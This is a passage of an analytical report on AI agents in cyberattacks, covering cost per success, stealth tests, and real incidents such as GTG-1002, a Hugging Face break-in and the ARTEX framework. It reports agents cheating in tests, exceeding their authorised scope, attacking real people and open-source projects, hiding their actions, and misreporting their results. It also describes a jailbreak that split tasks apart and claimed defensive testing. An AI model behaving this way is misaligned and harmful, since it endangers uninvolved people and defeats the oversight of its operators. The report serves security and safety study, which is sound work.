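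The value of a success varies even more than its cost. On one contract in the same study, a count of successes would score GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 equally, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it attacked many more places where the same flaw appeared.

### Fewer tokens, cheaper tokens and more successes

The cost per success depends on three things:

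(tokens per attempt × price per token) / success rate

The smart-contract study measures a fall in the number of tokens needed for a successful attack. Irregular found something similar on FrontierCyber, where GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's. With token prices assumed to be identical, Astra must have used tokens more efficiently.

The actual prices differed. Falcon Internet's company blog lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prices are right, a successful Astra run cost less than a successful Sol run only if it used less than 40% as many tokens.

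Astra also solved more FrontierCyber tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, 86 to 34, again a ratio of about 2.5. If both models had used the same number of tokens per task, Astra's higher success rate would have offset its higher price, and the cost per solved task would be about the same. A real saving would require Astra to use fewer tokens across all its attempts, including the failures, but Irregular's comparison covers only the successful runs.

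The drop in cost on Zero Energy is harder to explain. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which works out at $2.30 per million. According to Diario TI, the cost is based on public prices. If GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are close to GPT-6 Astra's, most of the tokens must have been cached, meaning earlier text that the model reread at a discount. Help Net Security gives no token count for GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the saving came from fewer tokens and how much from cheaper ones. Success rates don't account for any of the drop, because both models succeeded in every completed run.

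*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) separates the causes more clearly. It tested an agent at two model settings, Medium and XHigh, on writing a program to trigger each of 100 known Linux kernel flaws. Medium succeeded in 47% of cases at an average cost of $4.70 per case, and XHigh in 56% at $4.00. Each success therefore cost $10.00 with Medium and $7.14 with XHigh. The lower cost per attempt and the higher success rate contributed about equally to the difference. Each setting ran only once per case, so some of the gap may be luck.

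The same experiment shows that an attacker could save money on failures by stopping runs early. All of XHigh's successes came within 34 minutes, and stopping every run after an hour would have lost only two of Medium's.

Scaffolds can matter as much as models. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4-Pro in several scaffolds on the same ten tasks, which involved finding flaws in software:

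| Scaffold | Total cost | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | $8.58 | 10 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | $21.06 | 5 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | $49.34 | 5 | $9.87 |

The same model cost more than 11 times as much per success in the Cybench scaffold as in OpenCode. Cybench and EnIGMA cut off older parts of the conversation, which may have made the agent repeat work and benefit less from caching. Token-saving methods didn't reliably lower the cost. One of them, PAgent, raised EnIGMA's cost per success to $7.74, and all four methods tested made OpenCode more expensive. An attacker with a poor scaffold could pay more than the published figures suggest, even with a newer model.

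### Open-weight models

Open-weight models can reduce the cost per token much further. In July 2026 AISI compared two of them with closed models of similar ability on its self-contained security tasks:

| Models compared | Cost of a 100-million-token range run | Cost per task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

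The last column is the fairest comparison, because a model that always succeeds has the same cost per attempt and per success. GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker could pay a different amount.

On whole attacks, a low price per run doesn't guarantee a low price per success. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 but got no further, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek finished the attack. DeepSeek would need to succeed only about once in 240 runs to match the illustrative $283 per success, and ten failed runs can't rule out that rate. But if the same obstacle stops it every time, even thousands of cheap runs won't produce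 a success.

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for these models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from the self-contained tasks and the seven-month figure from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.5. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

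With a lag of this length, attackers may soon get a capability more cheaply and without enforceable safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Adding four to seven months to Astra's release date gives January to April 2027. That forecast is uncertain because AISI cautioned that its July result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

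The next major open model gave mixed evidence. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps completed (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
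| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to run any code | not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The 76.2% figure comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so finishing that attack no longer required a closed model. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 Opus 4.6 managed, which puts it about five months behind on this network. It was much weaker at writing exploits, so a single figure for the lag can hide large differences between skills. The institutes found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

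If Kimi K3 succeeds in one run out of ten, a complete attack would cost ten times as much as a run, so it would cost less than the illustrative $142 only if a run cost less than about $14. Before AISI had tested the model, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* predicted that it would cost much more than other open models. The success rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with needing anywhere from 2 to 400 attempts on average.

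### Costs beyond the tokens

Finding an attack can cost much more than the attempt that succeeds. AISI describes a model that found a five-step attack giving an ordinary user access to other people's work and data. The model used under £150 worth of tokens, but the whole project cost up to £1,000. Some of the difference went on comparing models, which a criminal might skip, but a criminal would also have to pay for failed searches.

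Several other costs rarely appear in the published figures:

- **Building the scaffold.** Someone has to write and maintain the software around the model. If this cost $50,000, it would add $50 to each of 1,000 successful attacks but $5,000 to each of ten.
- **Checking the results.** Without a program that confirms success, a person may have to judge what the agent has stolen.
- **Gaining first access.** A criminal may have to buy a stolen password, send deceptive emails or break into a public server.
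- **Infrastructure.** The attacker needs machines from which to run the agent and ways to hide who controls them. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model also has to pay for its hardware.
- **Being caught.** Detection can cost the attacker their access, their tools or their freedom.

With closed models, an attacker may also have to spend time bypassing the safeguards that AISI switched off.

*StealthBench* (2026) counts a successful attack only if a panel of three AI judges also considers it quiet enough. Each quiet success cost $0.54 with GLM-5.2, $0.55 with Kimi K3, $1.08 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2.05 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of quiet successes, but the open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, cost less per success because their tokens are cheaper. An attacker who can try many targets might prefer the cheaper models, while one who gets a single chance would have more reason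 to pay for Opus. These figures include the tokens wasted on noisy attacks, but not what an attacker would lose when a defender responded to one.

Despite these omissions, cheaper tokens can change who is worth attacking. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that small companies have been protected partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more valuable targets. An agent can weaken that protection without carrying out a whole attack if it makes the steps that need an expert cheaper. Irregular gives no figures for the effect, but the argument is plausible. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report also finds that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute".

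The effect of further drops in token costs depends on the attacker's other expenses. Suppose each attempt requires $168 in tokens and $2,000 in new access, and defenders stop half of all attempts. A successful attack then costs $4,336 on average. Free tokens would reduce that by only 8%, while an agent stealthy enough to succeed every time would halve it.

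## Stealth and judgment under test

There is little sign yet that newer agents are getting stealthier, though attacks would become much cheaper if defenders caught agents less often. The evidence is easy to misread because it covers three separate faults. An agent may try to avoid detection and fail, which is a lack of skill. It may not try because nobody asked it to, which a different instruction might fix. Or it may act outside its authorised scope, which is poor judgment whether or not the agent is stealthy.

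Testers can't tell whether an agent is unable to avoid detection or isn't trying to unless they count detection as a failure and tell the agent so, which few tests do.

### Evasion scores

The clearest comparison between generations comes from the evasion tasks in Irregular's suite of short challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Irregular's scores for whole operations and for attacks on real software both more than doubled between the two models. Evasion also had the most room for improvement among the short tasks, since Sol already did well on the others.

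This is good evidence that whatever made Astra a much better hacker did not make it better at these particular evasion tasks. Avoiding detection is presumably their stated aim, so a missing instruction is unlikely to explain the score.

This result is weaker evidence about stealth in general. The suite has 22 tasks in three groups, and Irregular doesn't give the size of each group. If seven tasks test evasion, going from never solving one of them to always solving it would raise a model's average by 14 points. Astra never solved two of the evasion tasks, so its 52% average would then mean a success rate of about 73% on the other five. It may be fairly reliable against some obstacles and unable to get past others. Equal averages could also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

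A flat score over two months doesn't show that progress has stopped, since scores on Irregular's hardest short tasks were also flat before they rose quickly in 2025.

Most cyber ranges provide little evidence about stealth, because nobody is watching for intruders. Even Zero Energy, which had automated protection, had no security team, so an agent that succeeded noisily there may have been unable to be quiet or may have had no reason to be.

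### Attacks against an active defender

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set attacking agents against defending agents on two professional cyber ranges, one representing a company and the other a military organisation. The defender had monitoring tools and 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attack. It could also block addresses, lock accounts and isolate machines. The contest then ran for about five and a half hours. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or a specialised security model from Alias Robotics, the company that led the study.

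All 10 attacks on the company network succeeded, and all 10 on the military network failed or ended in stalemate. This held for both defenders and for all five state-backed hacking groups the attacker was told to imitate. One was APT29, a Russian group with a reputation for long, stealthy operations, so asking for that style did not change whether attacks succeeded.

The military attacks may have failed because the attackers had too little time, rather than because the defence was good. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over a company range and about 48 hours in total for a military one. If those ranges were similar to the new ones, the military attacks would probably have run out of time even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run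 out of promising paths and were repeating the same scans. They may be right, but an unopposed agent that takes 48 hours probably also has long unproductive stretches.

The successes on the company network are only partial evidence of stealth. An attack counted as a success if the agent gained control of the domain (the system that manages a network's accounts) or spread to at least three machines, whether or not the defender noticed. In 8 of the 10 attacks, the agent took over software the defender used to manage the network's machines. The agent may therefore have outpaced or overpowered the defender without hiding from it.

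The earlier work also found that adding a defending agent cut attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%. Opus 4.6 was the only attacker in the 20 newer runs, so they can't show whether later models cope better with opposition. AISI has promised ranges with active defences, which could show this, but Zero Energy was not one of them.

### Cheating in AISI's tests

Judgment is easier to study than stealth, because transcripts of ordinary tests show what an agent touched. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automated monitor read the transcripts of security tests. It flagged a run if the model tried to reach its goal through a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives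 the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. All the rates are minimums, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

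The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the marking software for answers. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's systems by running code on an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI believes it could have worked against less secure systems.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. But a better model should meet fewer tasks that it can't solve honestly. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, a steady overall rate could mean they cheat more often on the tasks that are still too hard.

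When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Operators therefore need an independent record of an agent's actions to check whether it stayed in scope.

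### The July incident

A week after that study came out, AISI discovered a much more serious case in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, with internet access open and the developers' security filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

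The runs were not independent, so these rates are rough. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people will install. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

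Mythos 5 attempted concealment without being asked to, so other agents may too. It wasn't very good at it. A member of the public grew suspicious of the code, and AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI gives several causes: the task was hard, some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without leaving the intended scope, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet to deceive people. The programmer Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and lack of filters. These conditions made the attacks possible but don't fully explain them, since some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

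### Why Mythos 5 carried on

AISI and Anthropic published follow-up analyses on October 23. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions and let it continue from there, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The researchers then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It could go ahead even when it agreed that doing so would cause harm.

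AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the model's mistakes favoured finishing the task. It mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. Its judgment here was worse than that of earlier, less capable Anthropic models, which did this less often.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so the situation alone didn't produce the behaviour. But the comparison may make the other models look safer than they are, because the replays began at a point Mythos 5 had reached by itself, and another model might have gone wrong at a different point.

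In September, Anthropic analysed incidents in which its models attacked real systems during misconfigured tests. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30% of the time. The newer models were willing only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real target.

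### Astra's mixed record

OpenAI also reports large improvements. The figures below come from its GPT-6 Astra system card and are for models without all of the safeguards that apply to public users.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted flag outside the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
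| Tried to get around a refusal from an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The test with planted flags is the most relevant to hacking. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and hid a second, easier flag in the equipment running the test. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, which gave it good reason to take the easier flag, but it never did. OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test, but it had penalised cheating elsewhere in training. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services.

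Astra also reported its work more accurately. In programming tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, Sol misled the user four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to omit this from its answer. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, an independent tester, also found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, but it does not treat the outside tests as wholly reassuring.

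Another of OpenAI's results is harder to trust. OpenAI simulated how each model would behave on programming tasks from its staff. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

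On September 28, AISI published a test in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's security filters were off, and the targets were out of scope. Futurum Group adds that Astra still went out of scope in a minority of cases when the task spelled out its limits.

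These rates depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill at finishing. If Astra finished 90% of the attacks it began and Sol only 20%, each would have begun an attack in just under a third of its runs. The rise therefore doesn't prove that Astra's judgment was worse, but completed attacks are what matter to the targets.

The result is compatible with Astra's clean record on the planted flags, because a model can learn to leave the testers' equipment alone without learning to leave an uninvolved programmer alone. Good behaviour in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another, even when the developer never trained the model on the test itself.

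Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The failures were probably substantial, since a company doesn't lightly hold back a product it has announced. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at disclosing obstacles.

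### Training, instructions and skill

A supporter of the engineering view could reply that agents stray because of how developers train them and what testers tell them, so none of this is a limit on ability. Much of the evidence on scope and honesty supports this. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability. Anthropic found that more alignment training, which targets a model's behavior rather than its ability, reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training.

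Instructions help too. In OpenAI's simulated office work, a policy on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8%. Training seems to have helped more, since Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3% with it. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in one of the earlier incidents, became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

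But a fault that depends on training won't disappear just because models become more capable. It can get better or worse with each release, as it did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Instructions also have limits, since Mythos 5 kept attacking after AISI had identified its target as a real outsider. Developers have to find the problem before they can train it away, and Anthropic admits that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release testing.

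The reply is less convincing for stealth. Astra did no better than Sol on tasks designed to test evasion, so the problem is not just that nobody asked the models to stay hidden. They could still lack practice, since developers have little reason to train public models to hide from defenders. On the adversarial view, the problem is instead that an agent has difficulty learning from a defender it can't see. Irregular's two scores fit either explanation. A better test would run several generations of models against the same active defence, with and without an instruction to stay undetected, and count detections as well as completed attacks.

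Staying within scope matters most to a company that uses an agent to test its own network. A criminal may not care whom the agent attacks, but more people can notice an agent that enters unrelated systems, as happened when a stranger became suspicious of Mythos 5's code.

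## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Attacks on real organisations show how agents perform when defenders can respond, which few tests measure. Three cases have enough detail to compare: a spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025, a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026, and attacks since August 2026 that used an open-source scaffold called ARTEX. Agents did most of the technical work in all three, and worked fast. They were noisy at Hugging Face and in the ARTEX attacks. The spies and criminals kept some of the important decisions for themselves.

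### What field reports leave out

Investigators can only report attacks that somebody noticed. An agent that gives up at a login page leaves a few lines in a log that perhaps nobody reads, so many failures go uncounted. Quiet successes also go uncounted, which partly explains why agents have a reputation for being noisy.

Careless attackers are also easier to study. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how the security firm Check Point learned what criminals were asking ARTEX to do by reading the databases of ten badly configured copies. That sample would not include attackers who had secured their databases.

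Many of the detailed reports come from companies that sell protection. Microsoft published a long analysis of ARTEX on November 25, 2026, and four days later Pulapaka's *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (2026) used the same threat to present one of the company's products. CrowdStrike's advice on ARTEX recommends security software such as its own Falcon sensor, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). Vendors' reports are still useful because they draw on records that nobody else has, but it is worth checking whether their large numbers count attempts or successes.

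Often nobody knows which model an attacker used. An intruder used Claude Code in an attack on South Korean banks, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, powered some of the sessions. The attack is therefore not evidence about Anthropic's models alone.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

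In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's investigators noticed unusual activity and traced it to a group they call GTG-1002. They concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and had broken into a small number of them, according to Fox News' *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*.

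The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model it was doing defensive testing. Claude then mapped networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. It also documented its work so the attackers could build on it later. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People approved the major decisions. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company GitLab, puts the number of human interventions at fewer than seven.

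The share of the work an agent does is a weak measure of its autonomy. If an agent runs 5,000 commands and a person makes six decisions, the agent has done 99.9% of the work by count. But one of those decisions may be whether to attack a live server, and the intruder could lose all access if the attack goes wrong. GTG-1002's operators kept control of major decisions like this one, so the campaign doesn't show that Claude could have made them well.

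Claude also misreported its results. It sometimes invented login credentials or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its findings themselves. This is direct evidence of false claims in a real attack, but it is old. The investigation began in the month Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, a year before GPT-6 Astra.

There were good reasons to doubt the more dramatic accounts. Outsiders could not check the 80–90% figure, because Anthropic held the records of Claude's work. The company also had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and its monitoring effective. Press coverage inflated some of the numbers. TechRadar reported thousands of requests per second, while Fox News reported thousands in total, often several per second. The lower rate is much more plausible for an agent that has to read each result before choosing its next step.

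Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk groups. In Anthropic's view, the attackers stood out because their scaffold let the agent chain the stages together. This supports the engineering view.

In autumn 2026, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group still saw no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. He may be right about criminals and spies, but his view is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's agents had done in July.

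### The Hugging Face break-in

From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. METR investigated independently and reported on August 26 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

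If the attack's roughly 17,000 actions were spread over all 700 agents, each agent took about 24 on average. The group was persistent, but individual agents may not have needed to work for long or remember much.

The argument from compounding errors applies less to agents working as a group. A lone agent that commits to a dead end may use up its whole budget there. In a group of 700, hundreds can do the same and the attack can still succeed if one agent finds a way in and shares it. The agents also set up a shared memory, the message board, without help from a scaffold's designers. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that groups of frontier agents can overcome forgetting and repetition, but weaker evidence that a single agent can.

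All this activity made the attack easier to notice. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected it before OpenAI noticed that its agents had escaped, but too late to keep them out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

This case is better documented than most because investigators had the operator's records as well as the victim's. It is also the only one of the three known to involve an unreleased frontier model. But no human attacker was choosing targets or telling the agents to hide, so the case can't show how stealthy they would have been with such instructions.

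### How ARTEX works and who uses it

A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 as a tool for authorised penetration testing. It has no model of its own, so the operator connects one. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, describes how its agents divide the work:

1. A goal model turns the operator's request into objectives that the system can check.
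2. A planning agent reads a shared record of the machines and weaknesses found so far, then issues short instructions.
3. Worker agents carry out the instructions with ordinary security tools and add what they learn to the record.
4. The planner chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the system reaches its goal or a limit.
5. A reporting agent writes up the results.

Deng and colleagues argued that agents needed a planner and an external memory, and ARTEX provides both to anyone who downloads it. The developer withdrew the code on October 8 after reports of misuse, but copies still circulate. Check Point found 1,608 publicly reachable ARTEX dashboards. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running ARTEX or similar tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these probably belong to legitimate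 testers, so neither figure is a count of attackers.

On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, defence companies and others. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access under three hours after first targeting the victim. According to Infosecurity Magazine's (2026) summary of the alert, ARTEX generates noisy traffic and lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks.

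The attacker in the South Korean bank case fits that description. They left configuration files and session histories in open directories and typed identifying details into a prompt, yet the attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The case shows that a careless attacker could succeed, although poor operational security doesn't prove a lack of hacking skill.

Skilled groups also use ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six that have adopted it to speed up their existing work, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telecommunications companies. Nambiar called one of the autumn campaigns a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers. But Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike thinks the group behind it, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, was already sophisticated, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers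 target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Meyers is probably in a better position to judge, because CrowdStrike has tracked the group since 2021.

### Attempts and successes

The reported success rates of ARTEX campaigns vary enormously, partly because they count different things:

| Campaign | Attempted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, from October 17 | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 including likely cases |
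| Storm-0940, password guessing | 327 accounts at 8 organisations | None |
| Storm-0940, stolen ConnectWise credentials | More than 2,250 customer environments | More than 300 seen by one security firm |
| Theft of app-signing certificates | 10 online services | More than 300 certificates, 3 of which passed validation |

Vapor Panda's success rate could be anywhere from under 5% to about 70%. In its own report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine organisations, which is a safe minimum. The company later told the news site CyberScoop that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or, with moderate confidence, showed evidence of a successful intrusion, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That larger figure, about 140 organisations, is an informed estimate and may include some that the agents entered without doing anything further.

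Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, obtained credentials belonging to ConnectWise, a company whose software backs up customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the group tried to access more than 2,250 customer environments, although some summaries of the FBI alert say it gained access to that many. The security firm Huntress found sign-in activity in almost 1,000 environments and successful sign-ins in more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. If the same share held for all 2,250, about 700 would have been open to the attackers, though a successful sign-in doesn't mean that anyone stole data.

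The rate of 2,900 attempts per minute that press accounts often report alongside those sign-ins comes from a separate password-guessing campaign. That campaign produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026).

Neither result reveals much about the agents' skill. The attackers used the stolen credentials on customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress thought looked like a script working from a list. In a separate wave against 16 organisations, the attempts failed because most of the targets didn't use ConnectWise's software (iTnews, *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*, 2026), which even a perfect agent could not have overcome.

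The certificate thefts are a better test of the agents themselves, because Check Point found that the operator did little beyond checking progress and adjusting priorities. The agents broke into the targeted services and searched them for certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps. Only about 1% of the stolen certificates passed the researchers' checks. Some may have expired or become invalid after the theft, but a raw count would make the operation look far more valuable than it was.

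Agents' false claims may also inflate attackers' own records. Amazon's decoy systems captured ARTEX agents' logs between October 3 and November 5, but the company could not verify the results the agents claimed to have achieved on other people's systems. A researcher who added up those claims could repeat the agents' errors.

### Recovery and human help

AI agents can recover quickly from simple failures during attacks. In one case Microsoft disclosed, an agent searched GitHub for leaked credentials, used one to sign in to a company's cloud account and began taking data from a store of secrets within five minutes. Several of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface. About 28 seconds later it was using the right one, without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). The interface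 probably returned an error message, which is the kind of feedback agents handle best. It is uncertain whether the agent used the ARTEX scaffold, because Cybersecurity360's *Artex* argues that Microsoft attributed the case to agents in general, not to ARTEX by name.

Vapor Panda's agents also switched to another route when one failed, but a person helped them at important points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave them a 2022 export of the mail server's directory and a key from a 2024 leak, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Much of the access the agents then used came from the export and the key, so it is unclear whether they could have found another way in.

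### Cheap models in attackers' hands

ARTEX can run on leading American models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. These are capable enough and relatively cheap, and they have no observable safeguards when the user describes an attack as penetration testing. Vapor Panda also used mainly DeepSeek, along with a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

The failures in these campaigns therefore don't measure the limits of frontier models. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro was months behind the best closed models, and the Flash models are a cheaper line, so attackers probably gave up even more capability in exchange for a lower price and fewer refusals.

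One Vapor Panda intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone, 19 times the total in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The ratio is a poor measure of relative skill because the targets were different and the agents probably reread much of the same text. It does show that attackers can tolerate great inefficiency when tokens are cheap.

The successful attacks are equally poor evidence of what frontier models can do. The NCSC says AI hacking tools mostly exploit weak or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and other easy openings. A model can find many of these without discovering new flaws.

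### When speed can replace stealth

ARTEX doesn't disguise its activity by default. The NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Whether this trade benefits attackers depends on how quickly defenders respond.

Suppose an attack sets off an alarm at once and takes time *T*, while defenders need a random time, with average *R*, to shut it down. If response times follow an exponential distribution, the attacker finishes first with probability e^(−*T*/*R*):

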